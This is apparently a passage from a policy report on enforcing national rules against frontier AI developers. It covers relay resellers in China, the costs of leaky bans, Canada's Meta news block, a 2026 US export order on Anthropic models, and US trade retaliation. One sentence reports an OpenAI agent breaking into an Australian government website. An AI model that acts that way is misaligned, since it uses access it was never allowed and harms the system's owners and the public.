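The largest example of evasion involving frontier AI is in China. OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their services there, but some people reach ChatGPT and Claude through VPNs, as RTÉ reports. Others buy access from resellers, who pool many accounts on a server outside China and sell customers a share. The developer sees only the server's address, so it can't tell who or where the customers are.

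*80,000 relay servers help users in China* (Markovic, 2026) describes a count of these servers by the security company Team Cymru. Its researchers confirmed 10,867 in eight days of scanning data and later found more than 80,000, though some of that increase may reflect a longer search. The count doesn't show how many customers the servers have, since one server can have many or almost none. The servers were spread over 457 networks, and no hosting company had more than about 11 per cent of the first group, so closing down one host would achieve little.

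The Chinese authorities began to act against resellers in 2026. In May a reseller in Shanghai announced that police had detained him for 37 days for obtaining access to models illegally. China Newsweek's *这门“躺赚”的生意，要凉了？* (2026) reports that some competitors then closed, and that one wholesaler began to demand official registration from its resellers. On 8 June the Ministry of State Security warned that resellers might leak users' data or plant malicious code, according to China Central Television's *警惕“AI中转站”数据安全风险* (2026). But in October IANS's *Underground market for Anthropic’s Claude surges in China to circumvent blockage* (2026) reported that the trade had expanded rapidly.

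Customers of unofficial services do not always get the model they pay for. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) traced 17 such services used in 187 academic papers. They then compared answers from three popular ones with those of the official models. Of 24 connections they checked, 11 failed a test designed to identify the model from its answers. On a set of medical exam questions, one Google model scored 84 per cent through Google's own service and about 37 per cent through the unofficial ones. They did not test the other 14 services in this way, so those may be better or worse.

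### Why companies find evasion harder

A student can put up with a reseller that disappears next month, but a hospital needs a contract that protects patients' data and a supplier it can hold responsible. Fifteen of the services that Zhang and colleagues traced belonged to individuals who did not clearly identify themselves, only one had a valid corporate registration, and four have closed. A public body could hardly pay such a supplier without breaking its own purchasing rules. App developers have a similar problem because their products would stop working whenever the reseller lost its accounts.

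A better option for large companies is to buy through an office abroad. In September 2025 Anthropic acknowledged that Chinese companies were reaching its models through foreign subsidiaries, and it barred any firm more than half owned by companies in countries it does not serve (Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025)). An executive put the cost in the "low hundreds of millions of dollars", according to Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025). If that meant $200 million a year, it was about 4 per cent of Anthropic's 2025 revenue, twice the share estimated earlier for Britain. Some of the subsidiaries presumably did real business abroad, so not all of these purchases were evasion.

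In July 2026, Ant and ByteDance were reported to have kept using Claude despite the rule, through overseas subsidiaries and cloud services such as Microsoft's (Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Reportedly Moves Tightens Rules After Chinese Firms Bypass Claude Ban*). Anthropic responded by closing accounts and improving its detection. It had already tested a feature in its programming tool, Claude Code, that could secretly identify Chinese users. After this became public, Alibaba classed the tool as high-risk and banned its employees from using it (ChinaTechNews' *Alibaba Prohibits Employees from Using Anthropic's Claude Code* (2026)). Secret checks like this could also put off customers whom a developer is allowed to serve.

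Companies would probably get around a British ban less often than they got around Anthropic's rule. Chinese firms were breaking an American company's terms of service, whereas a British bank would be breaking British law and would have to answer to its regulator. But the law would have to cover both the sale and the use of the model in Britain, or the bank could buy access through its New York office. Lawmakers would also have to specify whether the ban applies to foreign software with the model built in.

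### What a leaky ban costs a developer

Suppose businesses supply a share b of a developer's sales in a country, and that after a ban a share k of those sales and a share c of consumer sales continue anyway. The developer then loses

1 − bk − (1 − b)c

of its sales there. The table applies this to Anthropic, which gets about 80 per cent of its revenue from businesses, and to an imaginary developer that gets only 30 per cent from them. The shares that survive are invented.

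| Developer | Business sales that survive | Consumer sales that survive | Total sales lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 5% | 50% | 86% |
| Anthropic, if firms buy abroad | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Consumer developer | 5% | 50% | 64% |

Anthropic would lose about $700 million of its estimated $810 million yearly profit from Britain even if half of its consumer sales there continued. If half of its business sales also continued through offices abroad, it would lose about $405 million. Either loss is far more than the $80 million cost of the hypothetical safety-reporting rule.

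Counting evaders also overstates their value to a developer, because many use free accounts, and a reseller's customers may share one subscription among dozens of people. A government that wants to pressure a developer can therefore concentrate on payments and largely ignore people who use free accounts through a VPN. The British government, for example, could order a developer to refuse British cards and business customers. A developer that kept billing them could hardly claim to have left the country.

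### Harms that still get in

A ban is much better at reducing a developer's income than at protecting the public. It can keep a harmful companion chatbot away from most local children, because that harm comes from using the product. But it doesn't stop people in other countries from using the model. If Britain banned a model that was good at hacking, a criminal abroad could still use it against a British hospital. Someone abroad could also make a fake nude of a British woman and post it where her colleagues would see it. A ban on selling ChatGPT to Australians would not have stopped the OpenAI agent that broke into an Australian government website.

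Models that anyone can download are even harder to keep out. Once a developer has published a model's weights, people can copy them, and a government can't recall those copies by giving the developer an order. The largest models need expensive hardware, so most people would rent access from a hosting company. A government could regulate that company if the company operated locally, but a criminal group with enough money could run its own copy.

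A ban may also push users towards worse products. When Washington cut off foreign access to Anthropic's latest models in June 2026, Lo (2026) argued in *US Anthropic ban is best advert for Chinese AI* that it was advertising China's open-source alternatives to the rest of the world. A British ban on Claude could have the same effect. If the replacement had weaker safeguards and its maker ignored British regulators, the public would be less safe, even if the ban hurt Anthropic. Ministers should therefore test the likely substitutes before banning a model.

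### Threats from both sides

Leakage weakens a government's threat most when the developer sells mainly to consumers, or when local companies can lawfully buy abroad. It also gives the developer a reason to wait, because each month in which people openly use the banned service makes the government look less able to enforce its rules, and ministers may prefer to settle before that becomes embarrassing. Ministers can reduce this risk by saying from the start that the ban targets sales, so that it isn't judged by how many people still get access through a VPN.

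Leaks also weaken a developer's threat to leave, because fewer of its keenest users will press ministers to give way if they can get round its geoblock. The developer could tighten the block, but only by spending money to keep out people who want its product. The threat would still worry companies and public bodies, which would have no lawful and dependable way to keep the service, so banks and hospitals would probably complain to ministers before students did.

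## Counting the cost at home when a service disappears

When a service leaves a country, ministers have to deal with what people have lost and whom they blame. The best evidence on both comes from Canada, where Meta has blocked news on Facebook and Instagram since August 2023. Losing a frontier AI model would probably do more damage, and the people affected would notice much sooner.

### What Canada lost

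The Media Ecosystem Observatory's *Old News, New Reality* (2024) compares Canadian news outlets' social media accounts before the block and a year later. The observatory, a university research group, gets part of its funding from Canadian Heritage, the department responsible for the Online News Act. It found that outlets had lost 85 per cent of their engagement (likes, comments and shares) on Facebook and Instagram. Other platforms made up little of this, so total engagement fell by 43 per cent. Of 713 local outlets that had been active on social media, 212 had stopped posting on any platform.

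An outlet can lose likes and still keep many of its regular visitors, so a fall in engagement does not show an equal fall in readers or income. The observatory also estimated that Canadians' daily views of news fell by about 11 million, but it had to rely on American figures for the number of views per like or comment.

Small outlets suffered most. *When journalism is turned off* (Parker, Park and colleagues, 2024) found that by the end of 2023, national outlets had kept or recovered 36 per cent of their Facebook engagement and local ones only 15 per cent. *The News Canadians Actually See* (Lavigne, Park and colleagues, 2026) found that engagement across all platforms fell by 89 per cent in rural areas within six months and by 48 per cent in large cities. Meta did not cause all of this decline, because several owners of local newspapers were in financial trouble at the time. Rural outlets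 also had few other ways to reach people online, and by 2025 fewer than 5 per cent were active on YouTube or TikTok.

Canadians kept using Facebook much as before. Parker and colleagues found that political groups were as active as before and that their members posted screenshots of articles instead of links. Policy Options (2026) published a call to repeal the Act on the ground that influencers and short videos had widely replaced reporting. The early evidence from Facebook doesn't support this. Engagement with political pages did not rise after the block, and the share of links in political groups leading to known misinformation sites fell from 2.8 to 1.4 per cent. That study ended in December 2023, though, and couldn't detect misinformation in images or videos.

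### What people noticed

In July 2024 the observatory surveyed 1,463 Canadians and found that only 22 per cent knew about the block. Most Facebook users said they still got news there. In the 2026 study of 1,518 people, 41 per cent of Facebook users knew that news outlets could not publish on the site.

Two polls from September 2023 suggest much higher awareness. In Leger's *Opinion on Bill C-18* (2023), 47 per cent of Canadians said they had noticed a change in their feeds. In the Centre d'études sur les médias' *Attitude des Québécois à l'égard de la loi C-18* (2023), 66 per cent of Quebecers said they had noticed the block. But both pollsters described the block before asking about it, which makes it easy to say yes. Only 32 per cent of the Quebecers said the block disrupted their news habits a lot or a fair amount.

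It is also unclear how many people changed their habits. The Quebec poll and a later survey by Université Laval (2023) both found that 29 per cent of adults had changed theirs, but among people aged 18 to 34 the Quebec poll found 31 per cent and the Laval survey 61 per cent. The observatory found no sign that Canadians were engaging more with news on other platforms, so some of those who reported a change may have changed little.

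### Whom Canadians blamed

None of the four polls below included a direct question about whether Meta or the government was at fault. Two came out just before the block, one from Maru Public Opinion (2023) and one in the Angus Reid Institute's *While Canadians say ‘Big Tech’ should pay to share Canadian news* (2023).

| Poll | Dates in 2023 | Sample | Who paid | Closest finding on blame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
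| Maru Public Opinion | 30 June–3 July | 1,530 | No outside sponsor named | 29% sided with the government, 20% with the companies, 51% wanted talks |
| Angus Reid Institute | 4–6 July | 1,610 | The institute | About half said the government should back down, 26% that it should stand firm |
| Centre d’études sur les médias | 13–20 September | 1,000 in Quebec | The centre, part of Université Laval | The government had more responsibility than Facebook for access to good news coverage |
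| Leger | 15–17 September | 1,564 | No sponsor named | 59% said Meta should lift the block, 12% that it should be free to protest |

A threat to withdraw a service can weaken public support for a law. In the Maru poll, support for the law fell from 58 per cent to 45 per cent after the pollster explained that Meta and Google intended to remove news.

Support looks higher in Leger's poll, taken after the block had begun. It found 43 per cent in favour of the law, 31 per cent against and the rest undecided, so about 58 per cent of those with an opinion supported it. The comparison is rough, because Leger's question did not mention the block. Still, it suggests that the block itself hurt the law's popularity less than hearing about it in advance, perhaps because so many people had not noticed it.

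Leger's 59 per cent doesn't show how many people blamed Meta, because people who blamed the government also wanted the news back. Opinion depended heavily on party. Angus Reid found that 75 per cent of past Conservative voters wanted the government to back down, compared with 32 per cent of past Liberal voters.

The wildfires of August 2023 should have been the worst moment for Meta, because people fleeing their homes could not share news reports on Facebook. Prime Minister Justin Trudeau called on the company to restore news and accused it of putting profit before safety. The Post Millennial, a right-wing outlet hostile to Trudeau, collected posts that blamed him instead, including one that read "YOU are costing the journalists money". A few angry posts chosen by his opponents are poor evidence of public opinion. Meta, however, evidently did not think the criticism was damaging enough to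 give way. In Leger's poll a month later, 10 per cent of people wanted news restored only during a crisis or natural disaster.

The opposition did try to damage the government politically over the law. GZERO Media reports that the Conservative leader, Pierre Poilievre, compared the law to *1984*, and an analyst it quoted expected no retreat without a change of government. In the 2025 election campaign, the Conservatives promised to restore news on Meta by repealing "Liberal censorship laws" (The Tyee, 2025). The Liberals won anyway, in an election mostly about other things, and then softened their position on the law while still in power. By October 2025, Meta was telling a parliamentary committee that it would gladly bring news back in return for an exemption (Osman, 2025, *New federal government seems more open to changing the Online News Act*).

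### Why child safety rules are easier to defend

Facebook's 2021 news block in Australia lasted only eight days, too short to show whether voters would tire of the dispute. Australia's social media ban for under-16s has lasted longer, and the government responded to poor results by raising the fines.

A similar ban has overwhelming support in Canada, according to the Angus Reid Institute's *Banning children under 16 from social media platforms widely supported by parents*. iNFOnews reports that three-quarters of the more than 4,000 people surveyed supported it, though most supporters thought parents should be mainly responsible for teenagers' social media use. In another Canadian poll, reported in Narcity's *Most want social media, chatbot ban for kids*, people were as worried about AI chatbots as about social media.

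Canadians also tend to expect companies to deal with such problems. In The Dais' *Survey of Online Harms in Canada 2025*, 47 per cent said platforms were responsible for fixing online harms and 21 per cent said government was. Most (69 per cent) wanted the government to make platforms act responsibly. A minister who starts a dispute over child safety therefore has a good chance of persuading people that the company is at fault.

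But these polls were about a rule that takes nothing away from most respondents. Adults keep their accounts under an age ban, and the children who lose theirs can't vote. Support might be very different if a company responded to a child safety rule by withdrawing its chatbot from everyone.

### Eighteen days without Fable 5

In June 2026 customers around the world lost access to frontier AI because of an American order. On 12 June the US Commerce Department barred Anthropic from providing its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, to foreign nationals without a licence, reportedly because the models could find serious security flaws in software. According to Fortune (2026), the order covered foreigners inside the United States as well as abroad, including Anthropic employees who were not American citizens.

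CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that the order did not require a general shutdown. But Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone that night, including Americans. In *Sovereign by necessity?*, Alan Woodward and Andrew Rogoyski of the University of Surrey note that businesses and government users in allied countries had no warning and no contractual remedy.

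The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June after reviewing the security concerns, according to Miller (2026), in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. The order had been in force for eighteen days. Access began to return on 1 July, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*.

This was a milder test than a developer's departure from one country would be. It affected only two models, so customers could still use older ones or switch to Anthropic's competitors. American companies were also without the models and had reason to complain to their own government. If Anthropic left only Britain, its American customers would keep their access, and British firms would have to complain to British ministers, who might have provoked the departure.

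Other governments moved to regulate developers despite the cut-off. The EU sent its first formal requests for information in August, and Australia announced its planned law on independent evaluation in November. But neither has yet had to choose between enforcing a rule and keeping a model its hospitals use.

Woodward and Rogoyski advise dependent states to negotiate guarantees of access, run models on computers within their own borders, keep downloadable models in reserve and share the cost of AI capacity with their neighbours. These measures would protect a country against the US government and a developer's threat to leave. But they would take years, so a government that wants to regulate developers next spring will have to do so while it still depends on them.

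### Losing a feed and losing a tool

Facebook's users could keep using the site without news, but when a software company loses access to an AI model, the work that relied on it stops immediately. A hospital that uses a model to summarise patients' records has to test a replacement before trusting it. Italy's programmers coped well enough without ChatGPT in 2023, but they were still writing most of their code themselves.

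Cyber defence is the most worrying case, because a British bank would lose a tool for finding flaws in its own software while criminals abroad kept it. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported in March 2026 that the best public models could complete more than half of a simulated attack on a company, for about £65 per attempt. But Woodward and Rogoyski describe the danger of dependence as mostly in the future, since most successful intrusions exploit basic failings such as unpatched software. Models have improved quickly since then, so ministers shouldn't count on the danger staying in the future.

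Leicht thinks dependence will extend to whole economies. He argues that firms with slightly worse AI could lose out to foreign competitors, much as high-speed traders lose to rivals who are microseconds faster. That may be true in software or finance, but it is harder to believe of dentists or building firms, because their competitors are in the same town and have lost the same model.

### What substitutes are worth

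Customers lose the difference in value between the model they had and the best one they can still get, plus the cost of switching. Suppose British customers pay Anthropic $1.6 billion a year, as estimated earlier, and get $3 of value for every dollar (an invented figure). If a competitor's model costs the same and is 90 per cent as useful, losing Anthropic would cost them about $480 million a year, before switching costs. With no substitute, they would lose $3.2 billion a year.

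A government can therefore cope with losing one developer much more easily than losing all of them. If a rule applied to every developer, each one that left would make the market more valuable to those that stayed, so they would be less likely to all leave. The risk that they all leave is greater if they all object to the same thing, such as handing over their model weights.

Downloadable models are a weaker fallback, at least for security work. Woodward and Rogoyski describe British and American government tests of Kimi K3, a Chinese model released in July 2026. Kimi K3 got all the way through a simulated company network once in ten attempts, while the best closed models did so six or seven times. The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so the gap would be smaller for ordinary customers.

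Leicht suggests designing public systems so that officials can replace one model with another, and keeping a developer such as Mistral in business as a shared fallback for European allies. He also warns governments not to force their institutions to use a worse domestic model just to keep its maker in business. Both pieces of advice seem right, though a fallback that nobody uses in normal times may not work well in an emergency.

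### Who would complain

Meta's block often hurt the groups the law was meant to help. Publishers lost readers, but they still wanted technology companies' money, so many pressed the government for more support rather than asking it to give in. When Ottawa resumed advertising on Meta's platforms, the chairman of News Media Canada, a publishers' lobby, called it "a real kick in the shins", according to BIV. The lobby had paid for a poll of 2,418 people between December 2024 and January 2025, in which 65 per cent wanted some federal advertising money to go to Canadian news media.

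An AI safety rule would have no such group waiting to be paid. Employers and start-ups would bear most of the cost of a withdrawal, and they would probably ask ministers to drop the rule. A start-up whose only product is built on Claude might fail within weeks. Parents' groups would defend a rule that protects children from companion chatbots, but a comparable campaign for risk assessments of biological weapons seems unlikely unless something has already gone wrong.

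### Would ministers give way?

Maru's poll, in which a threat alone turned a majority against the law, supports the view that governments will back down. So does the greater damage an AI withdrawal would do. The opposite view is that popular rules survive because people blame the company for leaving. Australia's age ban supports this only partly, since the platforms stayed. Canada kept its news law for three years after Meta removed news, which shows that a government can hold out when the public barely notices the loss.

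The sceptics are probably right about a withdrawal by all the main developers, because few ministers would keep hospitals and banks without frontier AI for long over a rule that most voters had never heard of. If one developer left and its competitors accepted the same rule, the government would be in a much stronger position, because customers could switch and ministers could point to the companies that had agreed. It would also help if the rule were easy to explain, such as a requirement to test products before selling them, which people already accept for medicines.

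Ministers could also make a departure less sudden. Public contracts could require a developer to give six months' notice and help customers move to another supplier, and regulators could ask banks to include the same terms in their contracts. The notice period would give everyone time to find out whether the developer really intended to leave. But such a clause would have been no use in June 2026, when the developer involved had only hours to obey its own government.

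## Preparing for retaliation by the US government

The US government can retaliate against a country's carmakers and farmers over a rule that an American software company dislikes. The stay-or-leave test used earlier doesn't include this cost, so ministers have to estimate it separately, using the disputes of 2025 and 2026 as some evidence.

### Washington's tools

Tariffs are the US government's most powerful tool for retaliation, and it usually imposes them under Section 301 when its complaint is about foreign regulation. It also has at least five other tools.

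- It can write promises about digital rules into trade deals, then threaten to withdraw the benefits of a deal if the other side breaks them.
- It can refuse visas. In December 2025 the State Department imposed visa bans on five Europeans it accused of censoring Americans, including Thierry Breton, a former EU commissioner who had enforced the bloc's platform rules.
- Congressional committees can demand documents, call witnesses and publish reports. In November 2025 Jim Jordan, who chairs the House Judiciary Committee, asked Australia's eSafety Commissioner to testify.
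- It can suspend technology agreements, as it did with Britain.
- It can limit exports. In August 2025 Trump threatened to restrict sales of advanced chips to countries whose digital taxes and rules he considered discriminatory. The order against Anthropic's newest models in June 2026 showed that Washington can cut off models too, although that order was about security and not about anybody's regulations.

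### How a Section 301 case runs

*Trump says the US will investigate EU trade practices* (Superville and Binkley, 2026) explains that Section 301 covers foreign practices that are "unjustifiable", "unreasonable" or "discriminatory". An unjustifiable practice is broadly one that breaks a trade agreement. An unreasonable one need not break any agreement, so this standard is easy to meet, though the practice must also burden or restrict American commerce. A Section 301 case has five stages.

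1. A company petitions the US Trade Representative (USTR), who has 45 days to decide whether to investigate, or the USTR opens a case without a petition.
2. The USTR asks the foreign government for consultations and invites public comments, usually with a hearing.
3. The USTR decides whether the practice meets the legal test, normally within twelve months of opening the case.
4. If it does, the USTR proposes tariffs or other measures and takes comments on them. Action should follow within 30 days of the decision, but the USTR can delay it by up to 180 more.
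5. The measures lapse after four years unless an American industry asks to keep them.

Britain has faced the threat of US retaliation once before, over its digital services tax. The Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) opened a case against the tax in June 2020 and found it discriminatory in January 2021. In June 2021 the USTR announced 25 per cent tariffs on about $887 million of British goods and suspended them the same day. It dropped the case that November, after a wider international agreement on taxing large companies, and Britain kept the tax in the meantime.

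Section 301 has become more important since the Supreme Court struck down Trump's biggest tariffs, which he had imposed under emergency powers without the investigation that Section 301 requires. A government now usually gets some warning before tariffs are imposed, but its exporters may postpone investment for as long as the investigation lasts.

### Tariffs imposed for other reasons

Some American trade actions against allies are not about digital rules, and it would be a mistake to count them as punishment for a news levy or a fine on Google. On 23 July 2026, for example, the White House announced double-digit tariffs on more than 60 countries under Section 301, accusing them of failing to keep out goods made with forced labour. In November, USTR (2026) found that excess factory capacity in 14 economies was unreasonable and burdened American commerce, and proposed measures against them.

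Tariffs imposed for reasons unrelated to digital laws still affect the bargaining over those laws. Korean goods face a 12.5 per cent US tariff imposed over forced labour, and Korea's industry minister has been trying to keep total tariffs within the 15 per cent ceiling agreed with the US in 2025. American negotiators could offer to lower the forced labour tariff in return for a change to a Korean digital law.

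### Canada gives up a tax and a levy

Canada's digital services tax would have taken 3 per cent of the largest technology companies' revenue from Canadian users. On 27 June 2025, three days before the first payment was due, Trump broke off trade talks over it. Two days later Prime Minister Mark Carney said he would drop the tax. He did so to restart the talks, according to The Canadian Press' *Carney says he won’t backtrack on digital services tax, streamers’ CanCon payments* (2026). Given the timing and the stated reason, Carney almost certainly dropped the tax because of American pressure, though he may always have thought of it as something to trade.

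The talks with Canada resumed, but Trump ended them again in October 2025, this time over an Ontario government advertisement that quoted Ronald Reagan criticizing tariffs.

The streaming levy is a harder case. On 21 May 2026 Canada's broadcasting regulator, the CRTC, said it would make large streaming services such as Netflix spend 15 per cent of their Canadian revenue on Canadian programmes, up from 5 per cent. On 3 June the culture minister, Marc Miller, told the CRTC to review the decision. Government of Canada (2026), the official announcement, gives affordability as the reason, since streaming companies might pass the cost on to subscribers. The government promised C$600 million a year of public money instead.

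Canada was certainly under pressure from Washington. Associated Press' *Canadian government tells regulator to back off on charging streamers* (2026) reports that the American ambassador had called for Canada to drop the policy, that the streaming companies' trade association had lobbied the cabinet, and that the two countries were discussing whether to renew their free trade agreement. Miller said that American objections to the underlying law were not the only reason for the change, which implies that they were one reason.

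But there was also domestic pressure. The Conservatives had put forward a motion against the levy the week before, and their culture critic claimed credit for the reversal, according to the Canadian news site rdnewsnow. Carney said nobody should have to pay an extra $50 for streaming because of the rule. The Cultural Policy Hub, a research centre at OCAD University in Toronto, says the government gave no objective evidence for this figure. The affordability argument is also weak because Canadians will now pay the C$600 million through their taxes.

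American pressure probably explains much of the plan to end the levy, but the case is less clear than for the tax. In September, after the talks had failed, an opposition leader asked Carney whether he would restore the tax and the levy, and he said no. He may have believed what he said about prices, or he may have wanted to leave room for more talks. Legree (2026) found in *‘Nothing further to report’* that a court filing confirmed the plan to end the levy even then.

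Either way, Canada got little in return. The USTR said Canada wouldn't "really get credit" for the change, according to Karadeglija's *Ottawa to ‘eliminate’ streamers’ CanCon payments, provide government funding instead* (2026). The talks collapsed on 21 August, and 50 per cent tariffs took effect on a range of Canadian goods. Carney promised to match them "dollar for dollar", according to AFP's *US, Canada fail to reach trade pact to avert Trump tariffs* (2026). The replacement funding is also less secure than the levy was because, as Geist points out, the 2026 budget provides it for only one year.

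Canada did refuse one demand about streaming, which was to give up its planned "discoverability" rules. These rules affect what viewers are offered when they open a streaming service. Carney named American pressure over them as one reason he ended the talks (The Canadian Press' *After U.S. targets culture, Bloc asks Carney to backtrack on DST* (2026)). The two sides dispute what Washington wanted. American officials denied that the French language was a concern, but Canada's ambassador confirmed that the argument included the amount of French content on American services, according to Geist (2026), in *Why Ottawa Will Likely Join the U.S.* There were also late demands about cars, so nobody can attribute the 50 per cent tariffs to the discoverability rules alone.

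*Culture Off the Table?* (Geist, 2026) suggests that the Canadian government now sees payments as negotiable but believes it must keep control over how culture is promoted. This fits the events well, but the government's position may also just reflect concern about votes in Quebec.

### Korea and the Coupang fine

In a joint fact sheet from November 2025, Korea and the United States committed to ensure that American companies do not suffer discrimination or face unnecessary barriers under digital laws. The same month, a data leak affecting more than 33 million people came to light at Coupang, an online retailer with headquarters in the United States and most of its business in Korea. In June 2026 the Korean authorities fined the company over $410 million, almost 20,000 times the maximum fine under Korea's AI Basic Act.

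In April, 54 House Republicans wrote to the Korean embassy about Coupang. On 1 July the House Judiciary Committee published a 35-page staff report that called Korea's treatment of the company "discriminatory attacks" and a breach of the trade deal (Yonhap, *House committee issues report accusing Korea of 'discriminatory attacks' on Coupang*, 2026).

The committee's staff described the fine as the largest ever on a single company and far above what Korean firms had paid for worse leaks. The first claim is wrong if it covers all Korean fines, because the competition authority fined the American chipmaker Qualcomm about 1.03 trillion won in 2016, then worth some $850 million. The second claim has more support. In 2025 Korea fined its own SK Telecom about $97 million for a leak that affected some 23 million people. But Coupang is a bigger company, and its fine was about 1.4 per cent of its 2024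 revenue, compared with about 0.8 per cent for SK Telecom. That gap still needs explaining, but it is much smaller than the gap in dollars.

Korea's industry minister, Kim Jung-kwan, replied that Coupang could not have grown so quickly if the government had discriminated against it. *US politicians misunderstand Coupang's role* (Lee, 2026) reports Kim's view that officials at the Commerce Department and the USTR understand the case much better than politicians do. He said many politicians wrongly think that Coupang sells American farm produce to Koreans, who know it for cheap goods from countries such as China. He says most change their minds when he asks what American authorities would do about a leak affecting 80 per cent of American adults.

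Coupang had spent more than $1 million on lobbying in Washington by April, which is very little next to the $410 million fine. If the lobbying improved the company's chance of escaping the fine by even a quarter of a percentage point, it was worth the money. An AI developer facing a large foreign fine could make the same calculation.

The broader claim that Korea is biased against American firms rests on statistics from ITIF, a Washington think tank whose funders have included large American technology companies. *South Korea's Antitrust Regime Burdens American Innovators* (Nicastro, Balbontin and Kim, 2026) compiles the competition authority's fines from 2016 to 2025. The average fine on an American firm was 21 times the average on a Korean one.

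A few cases account for most of this. Fines for abusing a dominant position made up 87 per cent of the American total, and without them the American average is only three times the Korean one. If the Korean average is the same in both comparisons, roughly one American fine in ten supplied that 87 per cent (13 per cent of 21 is 2.7, so an average of 3 implies that about nine-tenths of the fines remain). The Qualcomm fine alone must account for a large part of the 87 per cent.

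Even the ratio of three is weak evidence of bias, because fines generally rise with sales. The American companies that attract Korean regulators' attention tend to be giants, while the Korean average includes many smaller firms. Nicastro and colleagues make a fairer comparison, between each group's share of fines and its share of corporate sales. Foreign firms' share of the fines was 8 percentage points above their share of sales, while that of Korea's largest conglomerates was 8 points below. These figures are consistent with some favouritism towards local firms, but also with foreign companies breaking the law more often or in more profitable ways.

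Korea has not visibly retreated on enforcement. In October 2026 it fined Google and Apple over app payments, after a delay that trade relations helped to lengthen. But American pressure may affect new laws more than existing ones. Nicastro and colleagues attack a pending Online Platform Fairness Bill that would allow fines of up to 10 per cent of sales, and the US Chamber of Commerce publicly opposed an earlier platform bill in January 2024. There is little evidence of who stopped a bill that never reaches a vote, so a list of disputes over existing rules probably understates how well threats work.

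### Australia, Britain and Japan hold on

In April 2026 the Trump administration described Australia's plan to charge platforms that do not pay for news as "foreign extortion". Parliament passed the law in August anyway, with a higher rate than the government had first proposed. *Why some US Republicans want to punish Australia* (Gao, 2026) reports that some Republicans then called for retaliation against "loser country" Australia. At the start of September this was still only a demand, and the US government does not appear to have opened a case against the levy since.

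Gao thinks the charge closely resembles a digital services tax, which Trump has promised to punish. Supporters of such taxes argue that the usual rules let a country tax profits only where a company does its work, so they miss a company that earns millions from Australian users but works elsewhere. The US government objects that nearly all the companies large enough to pay are American.

Britain's digital services tax takes 2 per cent of the revenue that large search engines, social media services and online marketplaces earn from British users. It raised about £800 million in the 2024–25 tax year, and Britain kept the tax when it made a trade deal with Trump in May 2025. That September the two governments signed a technology agreement covering AI, quantum computing and nuclear power. Washington suspended the agreement in December, reportedly because it was unhappy with British progress on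 trade barriers, including the tax and food standards. The agreement was not legally binding, and the large investments announced alongside it were companies' own plans, so the suspension cost Britain less than a tariff would have.

Japan has no digital services tax to give up. In 2025 it accepted a 15 per cent American tariff and promised $550 billion of investment in the United States. It kept its smartphone act despite complaints from American industry.

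### The threat against the EU

The US has made its loudest threats against the EU. In June 2026 Trump threatened a 100 per cent tariff on member states planning new digital services taxes, according to Law360's *Trump Threatens 100% Tariff For EU Nations Planning DSTs*. On 21 July, 25 American lawmakers asked him to open trade investigations into European technology rules (Foo, 2026, *US lawmakers urge Trump to act against EU tech rules*). Two days later the EU fined Google €890 million for favouring its own services. The next day Trump announced a Section 301 investigation, said the fines on American companies would be "entirely reversed" and promised a substantial tariff.

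No formal notice of an investigation appears to have followed. The EU's AI Office sent its first requests for information to AI developers a month later, so the threat did not stop it from enforcing a different law against other American companies.

| Rule | American threat or complaint | Action taken | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada's digital services tax | Trump ended trade talks | Talks broken off for a few days | Canada dropped the tax |
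| Canada's streaming levy | Officials called it a trade irritant | None aimed at the levy | Canada is ending it and paying C$600m a year instead |
| Canada's discoverability rules | Demand for changes in trade talks | 50% tariffs after talks failed on several issues | Canada kept its plans |
| Korea's fine on Coupang | House report, letter from 54 Republicans | None apparent | Korea defended the fine |
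| Australia's news levy | "Foreign extortion", calls for retaliation | None apparent | Law passed at a higher rate |
| Britain's digital services tax | Section 301 case in 2020, new pressure in 2025 | Tariffs announced but suspended, technology deal suspended | Britain kept the tax in its 2025 trade deal |
| Japan's smartphone act | Industry complaints | None apparent | Act took effect on schedule |
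| EU fines on Google and others | Section 301 case and a substantial tariff | No formal case apparent | EU went on to question AI developers |

### Do threats work better against taxes?

The two clearest retreats in the table were both about money, but both were also by Canada, so Canada's dependence on the US market may explain them instead. Canada sends about three-quarters of its goods exports to the United States, while Australia sends less than a twentieth.

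Canada sold roughly C$600 billion of goods to the United States in 2024. If keeping a rule made it 1 percentage point more likely that Washington would impose tariffs that cut those sales by a tenth (both figures are invented), Canada's expected loss would be C$600 million of sales a year, as much as it is now spending to replace the streaming levy. Australia sold roughly A$24 billion, so the same risk would cost it about A$24 million. Exporters can sell some of those goods elsewhere, so the losses would be smaller, but Canada would still have far more reason to give way.

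Comparing decisions within Canada is better because the dependence on American buyers is the same for all of them. The government gave up two payments and kept a rule about content. Payments are easier to give up than rules because a finance minister can replace lost money but not a safety test that did not happen.

Child safety rules are even harder to attack because they are popular, usually apply to every company, and resemble laws in many American states. Congress has questioned Australia's eSafety Commissioner, but Australia doubled the fines under its age ban and has apparently faced no tariff over it. Britain's reported decision to narrow its demand for Apple users' data is the clearest sign that US pressure can work outside taxation. However, that demand would have exposed Americans' data, which gave Washington an unusually good reason to object.

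Like the age ban, an AI safety duty has American counterparts, above all California's Senate Bill 53. But parents don't defend it as they do the age ban, so ministers might find it as easy to drop as the streaming levy.

### No AI safety duty has been the target yet

None of the American measures in these disputes targeted an AI safety duty. The "digital trade alignment" that Washington wanted from Canada seems to have referred to the digital services tax and the streaming law, and the news law was probably next. Anton Leicht's prediction that developers would ask the US government to oppose foreign rules on frontier AI is therefore still untested.

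This offers little reassurance, because Korea and Japan impose only light duties and Australia's are still only planned, so the US government has had little to target. The first real test may come if the EU opens formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic. Australian ministers should see how the US government responds to those proceedings before they settle the wording of their own bill.

The US government might or might not retaliate. Its June order against Anthropic treated two models as a security risk, so it would find it hard to argue that such dangers are imaginary. But opponents of foreign regulation already cite the race with China. Nicastro and colleagues use that argument against Korean competition law, and it would apply even more naturally to a rule that delayed a frontier model.

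### Making a rule harder to punish

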